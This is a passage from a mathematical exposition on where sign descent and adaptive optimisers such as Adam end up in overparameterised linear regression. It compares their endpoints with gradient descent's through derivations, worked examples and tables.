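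The proof is by induction. Suppose the weights are λs for some number λ, as they are at the start, with λ = 0. The predictions are then λcy, the residuals are (1 − λc)y, and the gradient is

∇L(λs) = −(1 − λc)Xᵀy.

The gradient is thus a multiple of the same vector however far the weights have moved along s, so the next step of sign descent is ηₜ s if λ is below 1/c, −ηₜ s if λ is above 1/c, and zero if the fit is exact. The gap λ − 1/c follows the same rule as dₜ for one example. By the step-size lemma, the weights therefore converge to s/c if the step sizes shrink to zero and have an infinite sum.

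Adagrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each gradient entry by the square root of a weighted sum of its past squares. If every past gradient was a multiple of Xᵀy, entry j of this denominator is ν|(Xᵀy)ⱼ|, where ν is the same for every weight. Dividing each entry of Xᵀy by its denominator gives s/ν, so the weights stay on the line through s. Adam's momentum averages the past gradients, which are multiples of Xᵀy, so it changes only how far the weights move. Sign descent is RMSProp with β₂ = 0. When an entry of Xᵀy is zero, Wilson and colleagues define 0/0 as 0, which matches the convention sign(0) = 0.

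In the small case, Adagrad with step size 0.1 first moves to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The gradient there is −0.6 × (4, 3, 1). Adagrad divides this elementwise by √(1 + 0.36) × (4, 3, 1), so the second step adds about 0.051 to each weight. Gradient descent ends at (8/35, 11/35, 5/35), or about (0.229, 0.314, 0.143), with much less weight on the third feature.

The proof shows that the weights stay on the line, but not that they converge, which depends on the step sizes. Steepest descent under the l-infinity norm, whose steps shrink with the gradient, also follows the line and converges with any fixed step size below 2/(c²‖y‖²), which is 1/16 in the small case. The proof requires gradients computed on the full training set and a stability constant ε of zero. With a positive ε, the weights with the smallest gradient entries move a little less than the others, and the path bends away from s.

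The result also depends on the square root in the denominator. Shah, Kyrillidis and Sanghavi (2018), in *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems*, studied a variant of Adagrad that divides by the square of the summed squared gradients instead of the square root. If the gradients are multiples of Xᵀy and ε is zero, the size of its step in weight j is proportional to 1/|(Xᵀy)ⱼ|³, so the weights with the smallest gradient entries move furthest. For the input (1, 2) with label 1, this variant would end at (0.8, 0.1), where sign descent ends at (1/3, 1/3). Rescaling each weight separately is therefore not enough to make an adaptive method favour small l-infinity norms.

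### Why this endpoint has the smallest l-infinity norm

The argument for one example carries over to any data that meet the condition. For every interpolating solution w,

‖y‖₂² = yᵀXw = (Xᵀy)·w ≤ ‖Xᵀy‖₁‖w‖∞.

Since s holds the signs of Xᵀy,

‖Xᵀy‖₁ = s·(Xᵀy) = (Xs)·y = c‖y‖₂².

Combining the two lines gives ‖w‖∞ ≥ 1/c, and the endpoint s/c attains this bound. If Xᵀy has no zero entries, s/c is the only fit that attains it, because equality then requires every weight to have absolute value 1/c and the sign given by s. In the small case the bound is 1/4, while the largest entry of the minimum-norm solution is 11/35, or about 0.314.

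The second line also extends the share formula. If we define the share of feature j as wⱼ(Xᵀy)ⱼ/‖y‖₂², the shares add up to 1 for any exact fit. At s/c the share is |(Xᵀy)ⱼ|/‖Xᵀy‖₁. A feature's share is therefore proportional to the absolute value of its correlation with the training labels, not normalised for the feature's size, whether that correlation is real or due to chance.

### How special the condition is

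A single training example with a non-zero label always meets the condition, because Xs is then one number and therefore a multiple of the label. In this case c = ‖x‖₁/|y|, and Lemma 3.1 gives the endpoint found earlier.

With n examples, the condition requires the n entries of Xs to be in the same proportions as the n labels, which amounts to n − 1 equations. In the small case, the condition fails if the second label is 2 instead of 1. Then Xᵀy = (5, 5, 2), so s is still (1, 1, 1) and Xs is still (4, 4), which is not a multiple of (1, 2). Sign descent starts along the same line, but when each weight reaches 1/4, the weights fit the first label and give only half of the second, so they have to leave the line to fit both. The earlier three-weight example, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0) and labels 1 and 10, also fails the condition, since Xs = (3, 4) is not a multiple of (1, 10).

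If the labels contain continuous random noise, the condition fails with probability one for two or more examples. Given X, there are only finitely many possible sign vectors s, so the labels would have to fall exactly on one of finitely many lines. Structured data can meet the condition exactly, for example when every feature value is positive and every label is the same multiple of the sum of its input's features, without noise. The true weights are then all equal, and sign descent recovers them exactly, even from very few examples. Wilson and colleagues also built a classification data set that meets the condition with c = 4 for any number of examples. The adaptive methods trained on it fail on new data.

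Wilson and colleagues wrote that the general form of the solution is difficult to derive outside such cases. Three years later, Shah and colleagues wrote that it was still an open problem how adaptive methods with a general preconditioner perform on new data, even for over-parameterised linear regression.

### Many random features

The condition can hold approximately when there are far more features than examples. Suppose the entries of X are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let aⱼ be column j, which lists the values of feature j across the n examples. Then

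Xs = Σⱼ sign(aⱼ·y) aⱼ.

A short proof in *A Unified Framework for Uniform Signal Recovery in Nonlinear Generative Compressed Sensing* (2023) gives the mean of each term. Rotate the coordinates so that y points along the first axis, which leaves the distribution of aⱼ unchanged. The sign in front of aⱼ is now the sign of its first entry. The first entry of the product is therefore an absolute value, with mean √(2/π), or about 0.80. The other entries are independent of that sign and average to zero. Each term thus has mean 0.80 y/‖y‖₂, and with d features

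Xs ≈ 0.80 d y/‖y‖₂.

This is the condition with c ≈ 0.80 d/‖y‖₂.

The error in this approximation comes from the part of Xs at right angles to y. In the rotated coordinates it has n − 1 independent normal entries, each with variance d, so its typical length is √(d(n − 1)). Relative to the part along y, the error is about

1.25 √((n − 1)/d).

With 10 examples, the error is 12% for 1,000 features and 1.2% for 100,000. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, it is 39%, which is too large for the formula to be much use. Having more features than examples is therefore not enough to make the formula accurate. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 15,700 features for each example beyond the first.

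The same calculation appears in one-bit compressed sensing, the problem of reconstructing a signal from only the signs of its measurements. Here the labels are the signal, each feature gives one measurement aⱼ·y, and Xs points in the direction of the simplest reconstruction. *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* (Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues, 2012) bounds the random error for a wide class of distributions. Combined with an estimate in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012), this bound is of order √(n/d), which agrees with the calculation above. *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011) gives the size of c by showing that the average of |aⱼ·y| over the features is close to 0.80‖y‖₂, and that the probability of a given relative error falls exponentially in d.

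For 10 examples with labels of 1 or −1 and 1,000 features, c is about 252, so the formula gives every weight an absolute value of about 0.004. The resulting vector has an l2 norm of about 0.125, compared with about 0.1 for the minimum-norm solution. As d grows with n fixed, the ratio of these norms approaches √(π/2), about 1.25, so about 36% of the squared length of s/c lies in the null space and the two endpoints stay clearly different.

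These numbers are approximate because a multiple of s no longer fits the data exactly. With an error of 12%, even the best point on the line leaves residuals about 12% as large as the labels. Sign descent removes these residuals by changing the directions of some weights, and Lemma 3.1 gives no bound on how far this moves the endpoint.

The calculation also treats the labels as independent of the features. This is correct for irrelevant features, which match the training labels only by chance, but not for the features that generate the labels. A difference in feature sizes alone does not invalidate the approximation. If feature j has standard deviation σⱼ, the same derivation holds with d in the error formula replaced by (Σσⱼ)²/Σσⱼ², which is smaller than d unless all the σⱼ are equal.

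Features that are not normally distributed can break the condition however large d is. Ai and colleagues give an example with measurements of 1 or −1, which translates directly to regression. Suppose the features take the values 1 and −1 at random, and two training examples have the labels 1 and 1/2. The first label always decides the sign of aⱼ·y because the second is too small to reverse it, so changing the second label to −1/2 would not change s. As d grows, Xs therefore approaches a multiple of (1, 0), not of (1, 1/2). Ai and colleagues prove that this kind of failure needs a few very large entries in the signal, which here means a few labels that dominate the rest. If all the labels are 1 or −1 and the features are independent and symmetric around zero, each example contributes equally and the mean of Xs is exactly proportional to y.

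## Following sign descent on general data, where no norm describes the endpoint

Sign descent can fail to reach the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm with as few as two training examples. The analogy with gradient descent, which is steepest descent in the l2 norm and reaches the fit with the smallest l2 norm, suggests that it would reach that fit. Qu and colleagues describe Adam and sign descent as biased towards the l-infinity norm, but their proof covers only a single training example. The statement also holds in the other cases where the endpoint has a formula, because the weights stay on one line.

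### Two examples, followed phase by phase

The data are the earlier three-weight case, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 0) and labels 1 and 10. If the residuals are r₁ and r₂, the negative gradient is

Xᵀr = (r₁ + r₂, r₁ + 3r₂, r₁).

Under sign flow, each weight moves at speed 1 in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient entry. The residuals therefore change at constant rates until an entry reaches zero, so we can calculate the whole path exactly. The last column of the table gives the dot product of the weights with (−3, 1, 2), the direction in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction.

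| Direction | Duration | Weights at the end | Xᵀr at the end | Change in w·(−3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (8.667, 26, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 26/15 | (2.067, 2.067, −1.4) | (0, 3.467, −1.733) | −6.933 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 52/75 | (1.373, 2.76, −2.093) | (−0.693, 0, −1.04) | +1.387 |
| (−1, 1/2, −1) | 52/75 | (0.68, 3.107, −2.787) | (0, 0, 0) | +1.04 |

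At the start, the residuals are (1, 10) and all three entries of Xᵀr are positive, so every weight rises. The first residual reaches zero at time 1/3, when the second is still 8.667. The third entry of Xᵀr is then zero, so the sign rule no longer determines the third weight's direction.

Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues (2025), in *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization*, let a weight move at any speed between −1 and 1 while its gradient entry is zero, and prove that a path then always exists. They also give a test for when exactly one entry reaches zero, which compares the rates at which that entry would change if its weight moved up and if it moved down. If the rates have the same sign, the entry passes through zero and the weight reverses. If each movement would push the entry back towards zero, the entry stays there and the weight moves at an intermediate speed.

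At the first switch, r₁ falls at rate 3 if the third weight keeps rising and at rate 1 if it reverses. Either way, r₁ becomes negative, so the third weight reverses. The first weight reverses at the second switch for the same reason, since r₁ + r₂ falls at rate 5 before the reversal and at rate 1 after it.

At the third switch, unlike the earlier ones, the entry that reaches zero stays there. If the second weight moves at speed u while the other two move at −1, this entry, r₁ + 3r₂, changes at rate 5 − 10u. The rate is −5 when the entry is positive (u = 1) and +15 when it is negative (u = −1), so the entry always returns to zero. It can stay there only if u = 1/2. In sign descent with small fixed steps, the second weight takes three steps up for every step down, which gives the same average speed. Both residuals reach zero together at time 52/75 after the third switch.

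The endpoint is (51/75, 233/75, −209/75), or about (0.68, 3.107, −2.787). Its entries sum to 1, and 51/75 + 3 × 233/75 = 10, so it fits both labels.

Subtracting the first label equation from the second shows that every exact fit must satisfy 2w₂ − w₃ = 9, which is impossible if both |w₂| and |w₃| are below 3. The vector (1, 3, −3) fits the data and has no entry larger than 3 in absolute value, so the smallest possible l-infinity norm of an exact fit is 3.

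| Interpolating solution | Weights | l2 norm | l-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | (−0.286, 3.429, −2.143) | 4.053 | 3.429 |
| Sign flow from zero | (0.68, 3.107, −2.787) | 4.228 | 3.107 |
| Smallest l-infinity norm | (1, 3, −3) | 4.359 | 3 |

Sign flow ends about three quarters of the way from gradient descent's endpoint to the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm. The common statement that sign descent reaches that fit is roughly right here about the direction in which it differs from gradient descent, but wrong about where it ends.

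The procedure works for any X and y. Let S be the set of features whose gradient entries stay at zero, and F the set of all the others. The weights in F move at speed 1 or −1, and the velocities in S solve

X_Sᵀ X_S v_S = −X_Sᵀ X_F v_F,

where X_S and X_F contain the corresponding columns of X. In the last phase above, X_S is the column (1, 3) and X_F v_F is (−2, −1), so the equation reads 10v = 5. If any n columns of X are linearly independent, at most n − 1 entries can stay at zero before the data are fitted, because n zero entries would force the whole residual to be zero. With 100 examples and 1,000 weights, at least 901 weights are therefore moving at full speed at almost every moment until the fit is exact.

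### Why the smallest norm is missed

The gradient of the loss does not depend on the null-space part of the weights, so it does not pull that part towards any particular value. In the example, the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm has w·(−3, 1, 2) = −6. The second phase takes this quantity from 0 to −6.933. The third and fourth phases bring it back to −4.507, but only as a by-product of reducing the residuals, and it passes through −6 during the third phase without stopping. About 65% of the second phase's change to the null-space part remains at the end.

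Gradient descent avoids the problem because its updates have no null-space part. Mirror descent avoids it by first adding up the gradients, which gives a vector in the row space, and then applying a non-linear function to the total. Sign descent applies its non-linear function to each gradient before adding up the results. The two orders agree when all the gradients are multiples of one vector, which is the case behind the formula s/c. When the gradient changes direction, the sum of the gradients no longer determines the sum of their signs.

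No other norm can replace the l-infinity norm as a description of the endpoint on general data. Suppose that, on every data set, sign flow from zero minimised some norm N among the exact fits. Take one example x with no zero entries and the label ‖x‖₁. Sign flow ends at s = sign(x), so every w with w·x = ‖x‖₁ must satisfy N(w) ≥ N(s). Now let every entry of x except entry j shrink towards zero, keeping its sign. In the limit, N(w) ≥ N(s) for every w whose entry j equals sⱼ.

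This applies when w is another sign vector that shares entry j with s. The inequality then holds in both directions, so the two vectors have the same norm. Sign vectors that share no entry are opposites, which have equal norms by definition. All sign vectors therefore have the same value of N, which we can scale to 1. Any vector whose largest absolute entry is 1 then has N at least 1, by the inequality just derived, and at most 1, because it is a weighted average of sign vectors. So N must be the l-infinity norm, which the two-example calculation ruled out. A norm constructed after training can still single out the endpoint, as the work of Vaswani and colleagues implies, but it would have to change with the data.

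A weaker statement about size does hold. Leplat and colleagues prove that along sign flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the l1 norm of the gradient, and that the flow reaches zero loss in finite time if the gradient is large enough relative to the remaining loss. For linear regression from zero, their bound on the time becomes

T ≤ ‖y‖₂/m,

where m is the smallest value of ‖Xᵀr‖₁ over residual vectors r of length 1. No weight moves faster than speed 1, so ‖y‖₂/m also bounds the l-infinity norm of the endpoint. In the example m is 5/√10, or about 1.58, and the bound is 6.36. The flow actually takes 3.45 and its largest weight is 3.107.

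The bound equals the smallest l-infinity norm of any solution that fits the least favourable labels of the same length as y. For those labels, sign flow must therefore reach a fit with the smallest l-infinity norm. For easier labels, the bound allows a much larger norm than necessary.

The calculation also relies on the convention that the weights stop when the gradient vanishes, as in the usual discrete method. Without this convention, every gradient entry is still zero at an exact fit, so the set-valued rule would allow the weights to drift through the null space indefinitely without changing the loss.

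### The same failure in other norms

Gunasekar and colleagues showed in 2018 that, under squared loss, steepest descent in a given norm does not generally reach the solution that minimises that norm. Their Example 4 uses nearly the same data, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and labels 1 and 10. It uses the l4/3 norm, which raises the absolute value of each entry to the power 4/3, sums the results and raises the total to the power 3/4. Steepest descent in this norm moves each weight in proportion to the cube of its gradient entry. Starting from zero, the gradient is proportional to Xᵀy = (11, 21, 1), so the first step is proportional to (1331, 9261, 1) and barely changes the third weight.

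In their numerical runs, the endpoint of steepest descent in the l4/3 norm depended on the step size, and it differed from the fit with the smallest l4/3 norm even in the limit of infinitely small steps. Corners in the norm can't explain this, because the squared l4/3 norm is smooth and strongly convex. The order of operations causes the mismatch here too. The weights of the smallest-norm fit are the entrywise cubes of a single vector in the row space. Steepest descent instead adds up many such cubed vectors, and the sum is not usually the cube of a row-space vector.

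The result rules out the general argument that steepest descent must minimise its norm, but it concerns a different norm from sign descent's. The two-example calculation above gives a counterexample for l-infinity, the norm for sign descent.

Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in the l1 norm, reaches a fit with the smallest l1 norm on some data sets but not on others. Gunasekar and colleagues explain this by comparing it with the lasso, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. As λ falls from a large value to zero, the lasso solution traces a path from zero to a fit with the smallest l1 norm. If every weight moves in only one direction along that path, coordinate descent with infinitely small steps follows it, provided that it moves along the average of the tied coordinates when several gradient entries tie for the largest magnitude. If some weight reverses direction, coordinate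 descent can leave the lasso path and end at a fit with a larger l1 norm.

On the data of the worked example, coordinate descent reaches a solution with the smallest possible l1 norm, 17/3. The second weight rises alone to 32/11, where the second and third gradient entries become equal in size. The two weights then move together, the second up and the third down, to (0, 10/3, −7/3). So on this data set, steepest descent in l1 or l2 reaches the solution that is smallest in its own norm, but steepest descent in l-infinity does not.

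Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, restate the 2018 result for the whole family of flows in lp norms, with sign flow at one end. They write that a description like the one for mirror descent is not possible except for p = 2. Gunasekar and colleagues claimed only that they could not find a useful description for general norms. The argument above justifies the stronger claim for sign flow if the description has to be a fixed norm. Some less direct function of the data and the path could conceivably still identify the endpoint. Jacobs and colleagues leave that question aside and study how quickly such flows escape from saddle points.

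This difficulty arises with losses like squared loss, where the weights converge to a finite point. For common classification losses, the norm exactly describes the direction in which the weights grow.

### How the step size moves the endpoint

Sign descent's endpoint depends on the step size, unlike gradient descent's, because a step that overshoots a sign change adds an amount to the weights' null-space part that varies with the step size. The following runs all start at zero and use the data from the worked example. With a fixed step, the weights end up alternating between two points that differ by a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the table gives the exact fit that has the same null-space part as those points.

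| Step size | Where the weights end up | Exact fit with the same null-space part | l-infinity norm of that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | (0.68, 3.107, −2.787) | the same | 3.107 |
| 0.01 | (0.70, 3.10, −2.78) and (0.69, 3.09, −2.79) | (0.691, 3.103, −2.794) | 3.103 |
| 0.1 | (1.0, 3.0, −2.8) and (0.9, 2.9, −2.9) | (0.914, 3.029, −2.943) | 3.029 |
| One step of 1, then infinitely small | (−0.44, 3.48, −2.04) | the same | 3.48 |

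The run with steps of 0.1 happens to finish close to the fit with the smallest l-infinity norm, but larger steps don't generally lead to a smaller norm. In the last run, a single large step at the start leads to a fit whose l-infinity norm exceeds even gradient descent's 3.429. That step takes the third weight to 1, well past the point where its gradient entry changes sign, and later steps never fully correct the overshoot.

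Natural gradient descent shows a milder form of this dependence. In the version Gunasekar and colleagues study, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the second-derivative matrix of a potential ψ, evaluated at the current weights. With infinitely small steps it follows the same path as mirror descent, so the Bregman divergence identifies its endpoint. A finite step can take ∇ψ(w) out of the row space and move the endpoint. In the earlier example with the entropy potential, one natural-gradient step of size 0.1, followed by infinitely small ones, ends at about (0.511, 0.245) instead of mirror descent's (0.5, 0.25). Shrinking the steps restores the simple description for natural gradient descent but not for steepest descent in the l4/3 or l-infinity norm, so step size adds a complication there but does not cause the failure.

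### Smoothed sign descent

The most general convergence result close to sign descent comes from Ghane and colleagues in March 2026. They study updates of the form

w ← w − η∇K(∇L(w)),

where K is a convex function of the gradient. Choosing K(g) = ½‖g‖² gives gradient descent. To approximate Adam without momentum, they use the entry-by-entry rule

gⱼ/(ε + |gⱼ|),

where ε is the stability constant. As with Adam, training therefore begins like sign descent and ends like gradient descent.

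Their theorem guarantees that the weights converge to an exact fit at an exponential rate if the training inputs are linearly independent, the step size is small enough and K is sufficiently smooth. In an over-parameterised model, this is a stronger result than convergence of the loss, since the loss could go to zero while the weights kept drifting in the null space.

The theorem does not cover exact sign descent, because it assumes that K is differentiable and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. Sign descent corresponds to K(g) = ‖g‖₁, which has a kink wherever a gradient entry is zero, and the sign function jumps from −1 to 1 there. We also cannot obtain the result for sign descent by letting ε go to zero in the smoothed rule. The maximum rate of change of that rule is 1/ε, so the largest step size the theorem allows shrinks in proportion to ε.

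Even within the theorem's scope, the endpoint can depend on the step size. Ghane and colleagues' entry-by-entry example, worked through earlier for two step sizes, ends at

((2 + 2η)/5, (−1 − η)/5)

for every η between 5/54 and 7/54. Each step size in this range leads to a different exact fit, which is enough to prove that no description independent of the step size can cover all the rules in the theorem.

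They then ran the simplified Adam rule on the same data with ε = 1 and again found that the endpoint depended on the step size. The effect is easy to reproduce with their loss (w₁ + 2w₂)². Starting from (1, 1), sign flow would end at (0, 0) and gradient descent at (0.4, −0.2). The simplified Adam rule ends between them, at about (0.117, −0.058) with infinitely small steps and at about (0.108, −0.054) with η = 0.1, which is slightly nearer to sign flow. Gradients are larger earlier in training, and a larger step applies each one over a longer stretch of the path, so the rule behaves like sign descent for longer.

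A larger experiment used 100 examples and 200 weights, with normally distributed inputs, a small random start and ε = 0.5. Changing the step size led to different exact fits, but their distance from gradient descent's endpoint stayed about the same. That distance is therefore too coarse a measure to show how the solution depends on step size.

They also varied ε at a fixed step size and compared the endpoint with the fits closest to the start in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Large values of ε brought the rule close to gradient descent, as expected. For small values, where the rule most resembles sign descent, the endpoint was about equally far from the l2 and l-infinity solutions. If the common statement held on such data, the endpoint should have been close to the l-infinity solution. The experiment used a smoothed rule, whose final phase is still gradient descent, but the result agrees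 with the exact calculation for two examples.

Instead of a formula for the endpoint, Ghane and colleagues offer a bound on its distance from gradient descent's. In the limit of small steps, the bound for squared loss becomes

‖w_end − w_GD‖₂ ≤ M(2√2/μ + 2(L + 2)/α) ‖w₀ − w_GD‖₂.

Here w₀ is the starting point, w_GD is the point gradient descent reaches from w₀, and M and μ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n. L is the maximum rate of change of the rule, and α is a positive constant that depends on how strongly the rule responds to the gradients in training.

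The bound is proportional to the distance between the start and w_GD, gradient descent's endpoint, so an optimiser that starts close to w_GD must also end close to it. Ghane and colleagues point out that this limits how much the choice of rule can matter in fine-tuning. The constant is loose. It always exceeds 2.8, because M is at least as large as μ, so the bound allows the endpoint to be further from w_GD than the start was. For the smoothed rule, L is 1/ε, and the bound grows without limit as ε shrinks. By comparison, sign flow in the two-example case ends 1.20 from w_GD, which is 30% of the start's distance from it. That percentage stays the same if we multiply both labels by a constant, because the length of every phase scales by the same factor.

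### Newer attempts at a description

The same question arises for weight matrices trained with Muon. Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but equal singular values, much as sign descent gives the gradient's entries equal magnitude. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, note that this operation does not come from a mirror-descent potential, so the Bregman argument does not apply. They study how the weights' singular values change as the weights move through the set of exact fits, and derive a condition on the training inputs under which these values become more equal.

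This result describes a tendency, not an endpoint. They analyse a modified flow that keeps moving after the loss reaches zero, where plain Muon flow would stop because the gradient is zero. They justify the modification by Muon's momentum, which can keep the weights moving for a while. In their experiments, Muon's endpoints did not match the fits with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which a simple norm argument might suggest as another candidate.

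The problem that Wilson and colleagues left open in 2017 is still unsolved for sign descent under squared loss when the gradient changes direction during training. Ghane and colleagues name non-smooth rules and an exact description of the endpoint as future work. Until someone finds such a description, the reliable way to determine the endpoint on a given data set is to follow the path, phase by phase or with small steps, and to report the step sizes with the result.

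## Following the weights on irrelevant features

Following the path exactly works on a small data set, but it doesn't show how the weights on irrelevant features depend on the number of examples and features. A random model with a single relevant feature shows this dependence, but it requires two approximations.

### The first gradient

Suppose each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The relevant feature equals ay for some fixed strength a > 0, so its sign equals the label. The other p features are standard normal, independent of each other and of the label, and p is much larger than n, the number of training examples. The ideal weight vector has 1/a on the relevant feature and zero on all the others.

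At w = 0 the residuals equal the labels, so the negative gradient is Xᵀy. Each example adds y × ay = a to the entry for the relevant feature, for a total of a × n. Each example also adds a random number to every irrelevant entry, equally likely to be positive or negative. These numbers mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √n. With 100 examples and a = 10, the relevant entry is 1,000 and a typical irrelevant entry is about 10 in absolute value.

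Gradient descent's first step therefore moves the relevant weight about a√n times as far as a typical irrelevant one, here 100 times. The factor a comes from the size of the relevant feature, and √n from its agreement with the label in every example. Sign descent moves all the weights by the same amount, so a chance correlation of 10 moves a weight as far as a real one of 1,000.

### From the first step to the endpoint

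Let Z be the matrix of irrelevant features. Then

XXᵀ = a²yyᵀ + ZZᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of p squares and is close to p, while the other entries are only about √p in size. The first approximation replaces ZZᵀ with p times the identity matrix. This gives XXᵀy ≈ (a²n + p)y, so (XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ y/(a²n + p), and gradient descent ends with

relevant weight ≈ an/(a²n + p),
typical irrelevant weight ≈ √n/(a²n + p).

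Under this approximation, the residuals stay proportional to the labels throughout training, so every gradient points in the same direction as the first. The relevant weight therefore keeps its lead of a√n until training ends.

For sign descent, the second approximation is the one for many random features: moving all the weights along sign(Xᵀy) changes the predictions nearly in proportion to the labels. A movement of size 1 adds ay to each prediction through the relevant feature and about p√(2/(πn)) y through the irrelevant ones. The labels are therefore fitted when every weight has the absolute value

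1/(a + p√(2/(πn))).

On a new example, the relevant feature contributes a times its weight, with the correct sign. The irrelevant features contribute a random number whose standard deviation is the l2 norm of their weights. The ratio of the two is the signal-to-noise ratio, and a lemma of Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, converts it into an error rate: the prediction has the wrong sign with the probability that a standard normal number exceeds the ratio. The two methods have the ratios

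gradient descent: a²√(n/p)
sign descent: a/√p.

The table gives the results for n = 100, p = 10,000 and a = 10.

| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant weight (ideal value 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.00124 |
| Typical irrelevant weight | 0.0005 | 0.00124 |
| Signal in a new prediction | 0.5 | 0.0124 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.05 | 0.124 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 10 | 0.1 |
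| New cases with the wrong sign | practically none | 46% |
| Mean squared error on new cases | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Both models reproduce all 100 training labels. On new data, always predicting zero would give a squared error of 1, so sign descent has learned almost nothing that generalises. Gradient descent's predictions have the right signs but are only about half as large as they should be.

The two signal-to-noise ratios differ by a factor of a√n, the same as the lead in the first gradient. Gradient descent's ratio grows with √n, but sign descent's doesn't depend on n while p is much larger than n, because extra examples increase all of sign descent's weights together. To reach a ratio of 2, which means an error rate of about 2%, the relevant feature needs a strength of about 4.5 with gradient descent and 200 with sign descent.

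### How far to trust the approximations

For gradient descent, the first approximation is unnecessary. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, derive a closed form for (XXᵀ)⁻¹y in a more general version of this model. Applied here, it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of exactly a²√h, where

h = yᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹y.

With normal features h is close to n/(p − n), so the ratio in the example is about 10.05 instead of 10.

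In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the relevant direction can be noisy too. If every feature has noise of variance 1 and no label is wrong, their bound on the error rate is proportional to 1/a² + p/(na⁴). The second term is the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio above. The first term comes from noise in the relevant feature, which would lower the ratio in the example from 10 to about 7. They also allow a fixed fraction of the training labels to be wrong. With normal noise and p much larger than n², they prove that a perfect fit to such labels approaches the lowest possible error rate only if a is much larger than (p/n)^¼, which is 3.2 in the example. For sign descent, the corresponding scale is a = √p, which is 100.

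*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) studies the same two quantities for minimum-norm fits, calling them the "survival" of the true feature and the "contamination" from all the others. Adding irrelevant features harms the minimum-norm solution only after a certain point. In simulations by Wang and Thrampoulidis with 100 examples and a signal of fixed strength, the error rate fell and then rose as the number of features grew.

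The approximation for sign descent is rougher, with an error of about 12% for these numbers, so sign descent has to leave the line to fit the labels exactly. The relevant weight still stays small. By the earlier bound, sign flow's training time is at most ‖y‖₂ divided by the smallest l1 norm of Xᵀr over residuals r of length 1. For a normal matrix of this size, Gordon's comparison inequality, a standard tool for random matrices, puts that smallest norm at roughly 7,000 or more. The flow therefore stops by time 10/7,000, and the relevant weight can't exceed 0.00143.

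At that size, the relevant feature supplies at most 1.4% of each training label. The irrelevant features must supply at least 98.6%, so their weight vector has length at least 0.986√h, or about 0.099. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most about 0.0143/0.099 = 0.14, and sign flow gets at least 44% of new cases wrong.

### An irrelevant direction that never varies

Irrelevant weight can also build up without random noise, on a pattern that never appears in the data. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example in which each input is a signal of three numbers, described by three frequencies. The highest frequency never occurs, so its weight affects no prediction, either in training or on new data of the same kind.

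Gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value, since the direction lies in the null space. Sign descent moves it. In their test case, the frequencies have variances of 0.01, 0.0025 and 0, and the true weights on them are 5, 10 and 0. Following sign flow from zero gives this path for the three raw weights:

| Phase | Raw weights at the end | Weight on the absent frequency |
|---|---|---|
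| All three rise | (1.12, 1.12, 1.12) | 0 |
| The third falls, the others rise | (6.42, 6.42, −4.18) | −4.33 |
| The first rises, the second stops, the third falls | (8.19, 6.42, −5.95) | −4.33 |

The absent frequency ends up with a weight almost as large as that of the weaker of the two real ones. This does no harm until a disturbance adds that frequency to an input. Ma and colleagues measure the harm by the largest squared error that a small disturbance of fixed length can cause. When the fit is exact, this error is proportional to the squared l2 norm of the weights. The calculation gives 143.75 for sign flow and 125 for gradient descent, a ratio of 1.15. In training runs that started near zero, they measured a ratio of 1.146.

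Whether sign descent puts weight on an unused direction depends on whether that direction is a single feature or a mix of several. If the three frequencies were themselves the features, the absent one would always be zero, so its gradient entry would be zero and sign descent would not change its weight. Gradient descent gives the same predictions whether the features are raw values or frequencies, because changing from one to the other is a rotation.

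### A data set on which every new case looks positive

The classification data set of Wilson and colleagues satisfies the condition of their Lemma 3.1 exactly, so no approximation is needed. Each example has the following features:

- one true feature, equal to the label
- two constant features, always equal to 1
- one unique feature equal to 1 if the label is positive, or five if it is negative. These are zero in every other example.

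In a sample of 6 positive and 4 negative examples, the true feature agrees with all ten labels, so its entry in Xᵀy is 10. The entry for each constant feature is 6 − 4 = 2, and the entry for each unique feature is 1 or −1.

Sign descent treats all of these alike. Moving every active weight by 1 in the direction given by the sign of its entry changes the prediction for a positive example by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and for a negative example by −1 + 2 − 5 = −4. These changes are proportional to the labels, so sign descent ends with every active weight at 1/4 or −1/4.

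For gradient descent we need to solve XXᵀα = y. Two positive examples have a dot product of 3, as do two negative ones, and a positive and a negative example have a dot product of 1. The dot product of an example with itself is 4 if it is positive and 8 if it is negative. By symmetry, α takes one value α₊ for all the positive examples and another value α₋ for all the negative ones, so

19α₊ + 4α₋ = 1
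6α₊ + 17α₋ = −1.

The solution is α₊ = 21/299 and α₋ = −25/299. Multiplying by Xᵀ gives the weights.

| | Entry of Xᵀy | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature | 10 | 226/299 ≈ 0.756 | 0.25 |
| Each constant feature | 2 | 26/299 ≈ 0.087 | 0.25 |
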